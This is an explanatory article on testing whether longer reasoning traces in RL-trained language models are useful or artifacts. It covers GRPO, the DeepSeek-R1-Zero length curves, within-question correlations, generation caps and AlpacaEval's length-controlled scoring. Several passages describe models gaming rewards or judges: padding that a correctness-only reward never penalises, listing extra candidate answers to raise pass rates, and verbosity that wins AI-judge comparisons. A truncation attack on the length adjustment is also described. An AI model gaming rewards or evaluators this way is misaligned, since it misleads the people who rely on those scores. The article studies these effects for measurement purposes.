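# How to test whether longer AI reasoning is useful or an artifact

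## What growing answer length can mean

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. A common way to train one is to let it attempt many problems and reward it whenever the final answer is correct. During this training, the working often gets much longer while the scores rise. The extra text may be the computation that produces the correct answers, or it may be a by-product of the training that contributes nothing to them. A graph showing length and scores rising together is consistent with either explanation.

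### Tokens, policies and rewards

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step, the network uses the question and everything the model has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples a token (draws one at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the network again.

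In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and reward, and the rule that chooses its next action is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the choice of the next token as the action. The model stops writing when it produces an end marker or reaches the generation cap, the maximum number of tokens the experimenter allows.

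The tokens before the final answer form the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace could help because the network runs once per token, so a longer trace means more computation, and because an intermediate result in the trace becomes input for every later step. Sampling is random, so the same policy gives different traces for the same question, some short and some long.

*ReSyn* (2026) briefly describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training method behind most of what follows. The model samples several candidate answers to a question. A verifier, for instance a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model's parameters are then updated to make the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. The reward depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning trace.

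Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used version of this. It scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If *G* answers have rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage as the answer. If a correct answer consists of 300 tokens of solution and 2,000 tokens of repetition, the update makes both the solution and the repetition more likely.

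### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero curves

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI published *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company trained the model with GRPO directly from a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. The reward had one part for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, but no term for length. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

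The report shows two graphs side by side. In one, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rises from 15.6% to 77.9%. In the other, the average length of the model's responses also rises during the run. DeepSeek-AI connects the two in the caption, writing that the model "naturally learns to solve reasoning tasks with more thinking time". As further evidence, DeepSeek-AI counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, kept this interpretation of the graphs.

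Liu and colleagues remark that people often interpret the growth in length as a sign of advanced abilities such as self-reflection. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's results, links better reasoning to longer responses because the extra length may contain reflection and rethinking.

The graphs support less than that. The accuracy curve comes from AIME and the length curve from the training questions, so they do not show that the AIME problems the model newly solved were the ones on which it wrote more. There is also a break in the run. At step 8,200 of 10,400 DeepSeek-AI doubled the generation cap from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both curves jumped. This is the nearest thing in the report to an experiment on length, and it does suggest that some answers needed the room. But trainers normally give zero reward to an answer that runs into the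 cap, even if the reasoning up to that point is valid. A padded answer that ran out of space would gain from a higher cap just as a hard calculation would. (The sharpest rise in the word "wait" came after step 8,000, at about the same time.)

Responses don't always get longer during training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response length fell for both Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which outputs first shrink and later lengthen.

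### Four explanations for the growth

DeepSeek-AI explains the longer answers as useful computation. On this account, length is a mediator, meaning that training raises accuracy by making the model compute for longer. The best evidence in its report comes from the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, which used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. DeepSeek-AI also compared it with GPT-4o, a model without this training, by sampling many short answers from GPT-4o and taking the majority vote. With 16 samples per problem, GPT-4o used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1 and hardly improved. On AIME 2024, 64 samples raised its accuracy from 9.3% to 13.4%, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1. So using many tokens is not enough if they are split across separate short attempts. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length because the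 two models differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-AI also reports excessive reasoning on simpler questions.

The training loss could also lengthen answers. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's loss does this by penalising long wrong answers less per token than short ones, although length still rose along with reward after they removed this bias. DeepSeek-AI noted that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, may instead hold length down because it applies a small penalty at every token for departing from a reference model.

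When a set of questions varies in difficulty, length and accuracy can rise together, or one can rise as the other falls, even if neither affects the other. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) points out that difficulty is a confounder, a third factor that affects both, because hard questions tend to get long answers and wrong ones. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts DeepSeek-R1's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length, and accuracy is 93.3% in the third and fourth groups but 44.4% in the longest. Long reasoning may have lowered accuracy, or the longest group may just contain the hardest problems. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the DeepSeek-R1-Zero curves, because a pool of questions with constant average difficulty cannot by itself make length rise steadily over training. It matters more where trainers switch to harder questions as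 the model improves.

Reasoning does not reliably get longer as problems get harder. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), small models trained on the steps of a search algorithm produced longer traces for harder problems only when the problems resembled their training data.

Padding is text whose removal would leave the model's chance of a correct answer unchanged. It can grow even when the loss is unbiased and the questions stay the same, since a reward that counts only correctness neither encourages nor discourages it. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an experiment that directly rewarded longer responses. Average length grew substantially while benchmark accuracy stayed roughly level, which shows at least that a model can learn to write more without getting better.

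A penalty on length may fail to prevent this if it covers only some answers. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward penalised length only for correct responses. Correct responses stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones grew until they mostly averaged between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the cap. This was a single run of a small model, but one would expect this pattern when nothing in the reward discourages wrong answers from getting longer.

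*Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a policy may raise its pass rate by listing more candidate answers in a longer response. The extra tokens are not padding, because they raise the score, but the model may be no better at the task. They are still a length artifact, meaning length, or a link between length and accuracy, that comes from something other than useful reasoning.

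All four explanations can hold in the same run, and monitoring alone rarely separates them. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that mean response length grew to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones, and states that the observations "do not distinguish useful elaboration from verbosity incentives or reward exploitation". Separating the explanations requires changing the text or the training.

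### Three questions about one trace

"Is the extra reasoning useful?" can mean at least three things. Would this trace still lead to the right answer with some of its tokens removed? Would a model trained to write less be as accurate? Would any extra tokens help, whatever they say? An invented example shows how the answers come apart. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model writes:

> 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 340 + 68 = 408. Check: 408 ÷ 24 = 17, which matches. So the product of 17 and 24 is 408.

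The trace has a solution, a check and a restatement. If we stop the model after the solution and make it answer immediately (a forced answer), it will presumably give 408. The check and the restatement are redundant in this trace.

Now suppose the model does 1,000 problems of this kind, and its solution is right in 900 of them. The check corrects 60 of the 100 wrong answers but makes 5 of the right answers wrong, so the model finishes with 955 correct answers, or 95.5%. In 895 of those, the answer was already right before the check began. Someone who examined only correct traces would therefore find the check redundant 94% of the time and might well call it waste. Yet removing the check everywhere would lower accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while removing the restatement would have no effect on accuracy because it never changes an answer.

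Text that is redundant in one trace can still be useful on average. If a check finds no error in a correct solution, that is poor evidence that checking is useless. To measure how useful checking is, an experimenter has to include traces in which the solution went wrong.

Trainers could also train the model to write less by adding a length penalty, a term that lowers the reward for longer answers. The model might drop its checks and fall back to 90% accuracy, or its solutions might become more accurate as the checks disappear, keeping it near 95%. Deleting text from old traces cannot show which will happen, because only training changes the model's parameters.

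In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected traces from eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each point where a candidate answer appeared and treated everything after the first candidate as reflection. Over 90% of reflections did not change the answer. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. On these figures, most of the reflection looks dispensable, though not all of it.

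Kang and colleagues then used such traces as training data. They cut the traces at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, kept the total number of training tokens equal, and trained two smaller models on each version. Models trained on traces cut at the sixth candidate scored about 4 points higher on average than those trained on traces cut at the first. Almost all of the gain was in the models' first answers, and only 0.3 points came from reflecting afterwards. Text that seldom changed the answer in its own trace therefore still improved the models trained on it. These models learned by imitating finished traces, so the result can't be used to predict what a length penalty would do in reinforcement learning.

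To test whether extra tokens help regardless of their content, we can replace the check in the arithmetic trace with a row of dots of the same length. The network still runs once for every dot, but the dots are filler, meaning text that carries no reasoning. If accuracy over the 1,000 problems stays at 95.5%, the check helped because of the extra runs, not its wording. If accuracy drops to 90%, the wording mattered.

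Filler did not help older models on common benchmarks, but it can help newer ones. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. In the post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51% without any written reasoning.

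Each question calls for its own kind of experiment:

| Question | Experiment | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Would this trace still give the right answer with tokens removed? | Cut the trace short or delete parts of it, then take the forced answer | The model and the rest of the trace |
| Would a model trained to write less be as accurate? | Train again with a length penalty or a different loss, then compare accuracy | The starting model and the questions |
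| Would any extra tokens help, whatever they say? | Put filler of equal length in place of the reasoning | The model and the number of tokens |

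## Comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question

### Why pooled comparisons mislead

The simplest way to study length is to collect a model's answers to a benchmark, grade them, and compare the lengths of the right and wrong ones. The wrong ones are usually longer. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports the same tendency on three datasets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a re-evaluation of published reasoning models on six benchmarks, found that longer responses were more likely to be wrong, especially those over 10,000 tokens.

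All of these comparisons pool answers to different questions. An invented example shows what can go wrong. A model answers an easy question and a hard one 200 times each, half the time briefly and half the time at length:

| Question | Shorter traces | Longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 tokens, 90% correct | 4,000 tokens, 95% correct |
| Hard | 10,000 tokens, 30% correct | 20,000 tokens, 40% correct |

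Within each question, the longer traces are more often correct. But if we pool all 400 traces, the 255 correct ones average about 6,500 tokens and the 145 wrong ones about 13,400, and the correlation between length and correctness is −0.47. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because the hard question accounts for most of the tokens and most of the errors.

The pooled link between length and accuracy also appears in models not trained to reason. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measures how well length alone separates right answers from wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The score is the probability that length correctly ranks a random right answer against a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Reasoning models averaged 0.872 and the other models 0.878, although the researchers had predicted a stronger link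 in the reasoning models. A strong link between length and accuracy on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence about what reasoning training did.

### Correlating within questions

The remedy is to compare each trace only with the same model's other traces for the same question. Running the model 16 or 64 times on one question gives a range of lengths while the difficulty stays fixed. Suppose trace *j* for question *q* has length *L* and correctness *y* (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The experimenter subtracts the question's averages,

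$$\tilde{L}_{qj} = L_{qj} - \bar{L}_q, \qquad \tilde{y}_{qj} = y_{qj} - \bar{y}_q$$

and correlates the two sets of residuals across all questions. A positive result means that traces longer than usual for their question are right more often than usual for that question. In the invented example, the correlation changes from −0.47 to +0.10.

Before computing the correlation, the experimenter drops every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. All traces for such a question have a correctness residual of zero, so they provide no information about how length relates to correctness, but their varying lengths would still pull the correlation toward zero.

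Questions with long traces can dominate the result because their trace lengths vary by more tokens. In the example, the hard question accounts for ten-elevenths of the covariance. Dividing each length residual by the standard deviation of trace lengths for its question gives the questions more equal weight.

A mixed-effects model is a useful second check. It predicts the log odds of a correct answer:

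$$\ln\frac{P(y_{qj}=1)}{1-P(y_{qj}=1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L_{qj} + u_q$$

Here *u* is an offset for each question that accounts for its difficulty, and the sign of β₁ shows whether longer traces are right more or less often. This model suits a yes-or-no outcome better than an ordinary correlation does. But it assumes that a question's offset is unrelated to the usual length of its traces. This is false because hard questions get longer traces, so difficulty can still partly confound the estimate of β₁. Entering each trace's length as its difference from the question's average length avoids this problem.

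The last step is to repeat the analysis at each level of difficulty, since opposite trends on easy and hard questions can cancel out when the results are combined.

### Results from ten models

Feng and colleagues, in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, applied this procedure to ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, three Qwen3 models and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They used 300 competition mathematics problems from HARP, 50 from each of six difficulty levels, and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Sixteen traces per question gave 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces per model. They measured length in characters because the models divide text into tokens differently, and they never pooled traces from different models.

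For most models, shorter traces were right more often on both sets of questions. The mixed-effects model gave the same sign wherever the correlation was statistically significant. In mathematics, the effect was most consistent at the three hardest levels. On easier problems its direction varied, and longer traces sometimes did better for DeepSeek's models. So the negative link between length and accuracy remains when difficulty is held fixed, which one would not expect from the invented example alone.

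The researchers also measured how much of each trace went back over earlier work instead of advancing the solution. More reviewing was associated with lower accuracy for most models, but with higher accuracy for Claude 3.7 on mathematics.

These results are weaker because, for every model except Claude 3.7, the 16 traces came from four different temperatures between 0.3 and 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If a higher temperature makes traces both longer and less accurate, length and accuracy will be negatively correlated within a question even if length has no effect on accuracy. Subtracting a separate average for each combination of question and temperature would have removed this problem.

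#### The failed-step fraction

Feng and colleagues suspected that length was standing in for something else. They had Claude 3.7 convert each trace into a graph with one node per reasoning step, and mark the steps that belonged to attempts the model later abandoned. The failed-step fraction is

$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}$$

The failed-step fraction is the share of steps in a trace that the model later abandons, whether or not those steps were correct. If a trace has 20 steps and the model abandons 5 of them as a dead end, the fraction is 0.25. A model that never notices its mistake can reach a wrong answer with a fraction of zero.

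The fraction of failed steps predicted accuracy better than length or reviewing did. A higher fraction went with lower accuracy for all ten models, on both mathematics and science. How early the first failed step came made little difference. Claude read each trace to the end, so it might have marked more steps as failed in traces that ended in confusion. But it is unlikely to have based its marks on whether the final answer was right, because it did not have the correct answers and was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics.

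#### Selecting one trace out of 64

The researchers then tested whether they could use these measures to pick out good answers. They sampled 64 traces for each GPQA-Diamond question and each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and kept one trace per question. On AIME, keeping the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction improved accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice. Keeping the shortest trace also helped most models, but not gpt-oss-120B.

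Feng and colleagues present this as causal evidence. I​t is weaker than that, because selection changes which trace counts and leaves the text of every trace as it was. If a good start makes a trace both short and correct, choosing short traces will raise accuracy, even though making a bad trace shorter might do nothing. (They also deleted failed branches and let the models continue, which does change the text.)

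Selection by length can also fail completely. On another 180 HARP problems, choosing the shortest Qwen trace, or the one with the least reviewing, gave an accuracy of zero. The researchers suspect that Qwen's developers had trained it on these problems. Broken outputs are another possible explanation, because an almost empty trace would be the shortest of the 64 and contain no reviewing, so both rules would always choose it. Anyone who selects by length should read some of the chosen traces.

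### Questions the model sometimes solves

A correlation measures a straight-line trend. If accuracy peaks at a medium length, the correlation may be close to zero and hide the pattern. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore plotted accuracy against length in *To Think or Not to Think*. They sampled 64 traces per question from three Qwen3 models, on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured each trace's length in standard deviations above or below the mean length of the correct traces for that question.

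They then grouped the questions by how often the model solved them. On questions it solved more than 25% and up to 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the mean length of correct traces and fell when traces were much shorter or longer. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions. The researchers repeated the analysis with two Gemma models and a DeepSeek model and found broadly similar curves, though some were clearer than others.

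The way the questions were grouped guarantees some of the flatness on easy questions. Depending on the model and dataset, the model got 72% to 94% of the easy questions right all 64 times, so accuracy on those cannot vary with length. Accuracy also has less room to change when it is near 0% or 100%. If longer reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, accuracy would rise from 50% to 60% on a middling question, but only from 95% to 96.6% on an easy one. The curves show where changing the length could gain or lose the most correct answers, but not whether reasoning works differently on easy questions.

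Feng and colleagues found the clearest effects on the hardest problems, which may seem to conflict with these results, but they measured difficulty differently. They used HARP's difficulty levels, which come from people, while He and colleagues used each model's own success rate. A problem that is hard for students may be one that a strong model solves half the time. Grouping problems by the model's success rate is more informative for analyzing length, as long as the experimenter estimates that rate from enough samples.

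### Long traces after bad starts

Comparing reasoning traces for the same question controls for differences between questions but not between attempts. A model tends to write more when an attempt goes badly, and those attempts are also more likely to end in a wrong answer.

Suppose 70% of a model's attempts at a question start well, finish in 4,000 tokens and are right 95% of the time. The other 30% start with a mistake, which the model detects before trying again. These attempts finish in 12,000 tokens and are right 50% of the time. Within this one question, the correlation between length and correctness is −0.53, even though the extra tokens were useful. If the model had always stopped at 4,000 tokens, the bad starts would have stayed wrong and its accuracy would have been 66.5% instead of 81.5%.

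We should therefore expect a negative correlation between length and accuracy within questions both when long reasoning leads the model astray and when it rescues some of the attempts that began badly. The results for the failed-step fraction fit either explanation, because a trace has many abandoned attempts when things went wrong early or often. The bias can also run the other way, because a model that gives up when it is stuck will produce short wrong answers, which make length look helpful.

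Neither more samples nor finer matching on difficulty solves this. *U-Space* points out that even comparing traces of similar length "remains observational". To go further without changing any text, the experimenter has to match the attempts themselves.

### Pairing answers that follow the same plan

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to do this. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same questions and looked for pairs of traces that used the same plan, where the longer trace had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter. Both traces were the model's own work, so there was no risk of off-distribution text, meaning text the model would be unlikely to write itself. The outcome is

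$$\Delta = \text{accuracy of longer traces} - \text{accuracy of shorter traces}$$

Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer affect the result. A difference of 0.02 means that out of 1,000 pairs, there were 20 more in which only the longer trace was right than in which only the shorter trace was right.

The method depends on deciding when two traces share a plan. The researchers masked the numbers in each candidate pair and had a Qwen model judge whether the approaches matched, regardless of the results. On GSM8K, a program first checked that both traces performed the same arithmetic operations in the same order of dependence. MATH-500 problems are too symbolic for this check, so the researchers relied on the judge alone. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 also judge 6,065 MATH-500 pairs, including all those with one right and one wrong answer.

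For one model, Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the correlation between length and accuracy in ordinary samples was −0.252. When the plan was held fixed, the effect of length fell to about zero. Some of that drop may come from comparing traces within a question rather than from matching their plans.

The results on MATH-500, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Models | Δ with the Qwen judge | Δ with the Claude judge |
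|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

Using at least 50% more tokens on the same plan made almost no difference for most reasoning models, including Qwen3, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Mistral's Magistral and gpt-oss. This is evidence against both the view that long traces are harmful in themselves and the view that any additional computation helps.

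There were two exceptions. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are smaller models DeepSeek trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, did slightly better with longer traces on both benchmarks. The 8B version gained 4.6 points on GSM8K. Other developers' models with the same base, teacher and training recipe showed no gain, so Wang and Reid attribute the effect to the specific weights DeepSeek released. Two of the five models do not show the effect clearly on their own. The second exception was on GSM8K, where models without reasoning training also gained, with Mistral-7B gaining 7.9 points. On MATH-500 those models gained nothing, and whether they lost anything depended on the choice of judge.

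#### What the extra tokens did

Wang and Reid also had a model sort the additional text in the longer traces into ten categories, such as elaborating, restating, checking a step, and testing an answer by putting it back into the problem. The model was not told which trace was right. Wang and Reid then compared the pairs in which the longer trace was right with those in which the shorter one was.

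Elaboration and restatement were no more common in wins than in losses for any group of models. Checking was more common in wins for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and the other reasoning models, and testing was also more common in wins for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. Labelling with a second model gave the same results, and two word-frequency analyses that used no model were consistent with them.

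#### What same-plan pairs leave out

Matching answers by plan excludes many cases where a model abandons a failing approach and succeeds with another, because those traces often have no shorter match with the same plan. Switching approaches is one of the main ways long reasoning could help, but this comparison provides little evidence about it. It measures the value of writing more about a single approach.

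Attempts that follow the same plan can still differ. Two traces can set up the same equation, but one may contain a slip that the model needs another 1,000 tokens to find. A difference near zero between longer and shorter traces may therefore be the result of two effects that cancel, if longer traces contain more slips but checking corrects some of the answers. Separating these effects requires changing the text of the traces, as Wang and Reid did in a further experiment.

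### Answers that reach the generation cap

The generation cap can by itself produce a link between length and errors, because it cuts off only long traces, and unfinished answers normally count as wrong. Comparing traces within a question does not remove this effect, because the cap also cuts off the longest of the 16 or 64 traces for a single question.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, split accuracy under a cap of *b* tokens into two parts:

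$$\text{Acc}(b) = \alpha_c F(b) + \alpha_t\,(1 - F(b))$$

*F*(*b*) is the share of traces that finish within a cap of *b* tokens, α_c is the accuracy of the finished traces, and α_t is the accuracy of the unfinished ones. With a cap of 512 tokens on GSM8K, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the unfinished traces, 31.8% were marked right because the researchers' program accepted an answer it could find in the partial text. Overall accuracy was therefore 56.9%.

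Those figures understate how well long reasoning works, because most of the unfinished traces would have ended correctly. When Nie and colleagues raised the cap to 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose to about the level the model reached without written reasoning, roughly 93%. Difficulty also explains part of the gap, because the traces that finish early belong mostly to easy questions. On harder problems, even a much larger cap may be too small. On MATH-500, 55.3% of traces were unfinished at 4,096 tokens.

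A small change in the token cap can have a large effect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the cap from 256 to 512 tokens reduced unfinished answers from 59.2% to 3.0% and increased accuracy from 51.55% to 92.04%. A cap can also exaggerate differences in difficulty. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a 4,096-token cap cut off 90% of a small model's answers to hard logic puzzles and 25% of its answers to easy ones.

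#### How much of a fall could the cap explain?

Zhai and colleagues, in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, sampled four models three times each on 150 MATH-500 problems, with a stated cap of 8,192 tokens. The ten length groups mentioned in the previous section, known as deciles, each hold 45 of a model's 450 traces. Accuracy in the longest decile differed greatly between models:

| Model | Accuracy in the best decile | Accuracy in the longest decile | Mean length in the longest decile |
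|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 91.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100.0% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

Zhai and colleagues interpret the steep falls for DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B as a sign that these models are struggling when they write unusually long traces. They do not report how many traces reached the cap, but the averages put a limit on that number.

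The first difficulty is that the paper doesn't make clear whether it measures length in words or tokens. The table of deciles gives lengths in words, but elsewhere the paper gives the overall average for DeepSeek-R1, 1,106, in tokens. Suppose first that the lengths are in tokens. DeepSeek-R1's ninth decile averages 2,580, so every trace in the tenth is at least that long. Since the tenth averages only 4,525, at most 15 of its 45 traces can have reached the 8,192-token limit. If all 15 would have ended correctly with more room, accuracy in the longest decile would be 77.8% instead of 44.4%, and the drop from the best decile would be about 16 percentage points instead of 49.

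If the lengths are in words, at about 1.5 tokens per word, the cap comes at about 5,500 words, and up to 30 of the 45 traces in that decile could have reached it. Only 25 of the 45 were wrong, so unfinished answers could account for the whole fall in accuracy. These are upper limits, not estimates, but they are too high for the decile table to count as evidence that long reasoning harms accuracy.

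The other models' results add to the doubt. Qwen3's longest traces average 8,898, which exceeds the stated cap of 8,192 in either unit, so the cap cannot have applied to them. Qwen3 also shows the smallest fall. A cap that cut off only the other models' traces would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency for Qwen3 to write at length whether or not it is struggling. DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B still show a rise and fall when the traces are split by difficulty level, but this does not rule out a cap, which would cut off the longest traces at every level.

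A separate evaluation suggests that something lowered the scores. R1-Distill-7B averages about 71% across the ten deciles, whereas *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports 94.1% for it on all of MATH-500 with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The cap can't be the only reason for the gap, because the model's second-shortest decile, with a mean length of 298, has an accuracy of only 71.1%, and no trace there came near the cap. The choice of problems, the sampling settings or the marking may also have contributed.

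#### Raising the cap

The direct test is to raise the token cap and repeat the analysis, which sometimes changes the results very little. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) raised a cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, which reduced unfinished answers from 9.6% to 3.2%. The set of questions that counted as hard changed no more than it did between two runs of the same evaluation.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test on a small DeepSeek model, whose accuracy fell when its outputs became very long. The researchers doubled the output limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and because accuracy still fell, they concluded that unfinished answers were not the cause. But unfinished answers may still explain the fall, since most traces that passed 32,000 tokens also passed 64,000, leaving the share of unfinished answers about the same. The test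 does show that a higher limit would not have helped, perhaps because the model was repeating itself and would never have stopped. Not finishing is a real failure of the model, but it is different from reasoning to a wrong conclusion.

*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) recommends a length cap that leaves fewer than 5% of answers unfinished. That is sensible for measuring average accuracy but too loose for studying length. If 5% of all answers are unfinished and all of them fall in the longest decile, they make up half of that decile. The experimenter therefore needs to know the share of unfinished answers in each length decile.

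Leaving unfinished traces out of the analysis creates a different bias, because it removes the attempts that were going worst and makes the remaining long traces look better than they should. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that, among responses that finished, longer ones were still wrong more often, but it pooled different questions, so difficulty could explain the result. It is safer to calculate the correlation between length and correctness within each question twice, counting all unfinished answers as wrong the first time and as right the second. If the sign changes, the data cannot show whether longer traces do better or worse.

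## Length-controlled scoring taken from preference studies

A model often writes more after reasoning training, so comparing its scores from before and after mixes any effect of length with everything else that training changed. Researchers who evaluate chat assistants handle a similar problem with a regression that estimates what the score would be if both models wrote the same amount. The regression works well for chat, but when applied to reasoning accuracy, it can remove the effect being studied.

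### Judges that prefer longer answers

No program can check the answer to a request like "help me plan a weekend in Rome", so developers show two models' answers to a person or another language model and ask which is better. Both kinds of judge tend to favour longer answers, so a model can win more comparisons just by writing more. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of models with 13 billion parameters in which the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer. It also cites evidence that models trained on such preferences can write much longer answers than either the preferred or the rejected ones in their training data.

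AlpacaEval is a benchmark of this kind with 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo then judges each pair of answers by giving the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's designers did not control for length at first because they had found similar biases in human judges.

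*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a developer could inflate a model's win rate by prompting it for more detail. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible" raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

### The AlpacaEval regression

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, with answers *z*_m and *z*_b, it predicts

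$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function converts any number into a probability. The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline and is the same for every instruction.

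The length term takes the difference in length between the two answers, divides it by the standard deviation of that difference, and applies the tanh function. Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, lengthening an answer that is already much longer than the other has little effect. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.

In the instruction term, γ is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and ψ lets that difficulty matter more for some models than for others. The baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks, for example. Including difficulty makes the other estimates more precise. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ once from all the models together and then fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the other models' scores.

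If the two answers have the same length, the length term is zero. The adjusted win rate is therefore the average prediction over the 805 instructions without that term:

$$\text{adjusted win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_x}}$$

Here *s*_x is the model term plus the instruction term, and the fraction inside the sum is the logistic function written out.

Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or about 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Without the length term, it is 40%. The regression attributes the difference to the judge's preference for longer answers.

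The adjustment made AlpacaEval much harder to exploit. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. Over all the models tested this way, the normalised standard deviation of the win rate across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. Models with short answers gained most. For example, the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model moved up 20 places on the leaderboard.

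Adjusting for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the evidence for this improvement is less firm (p = 0.07). The rise suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than the human voters did. It does not prove that the adjusted score is free of length bias, because the voters may also be swayed by length.

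#### The truncation attack

The regression can give a wrong result when the quality of an answer determines its length. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the very short answers lost, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at full length. The adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

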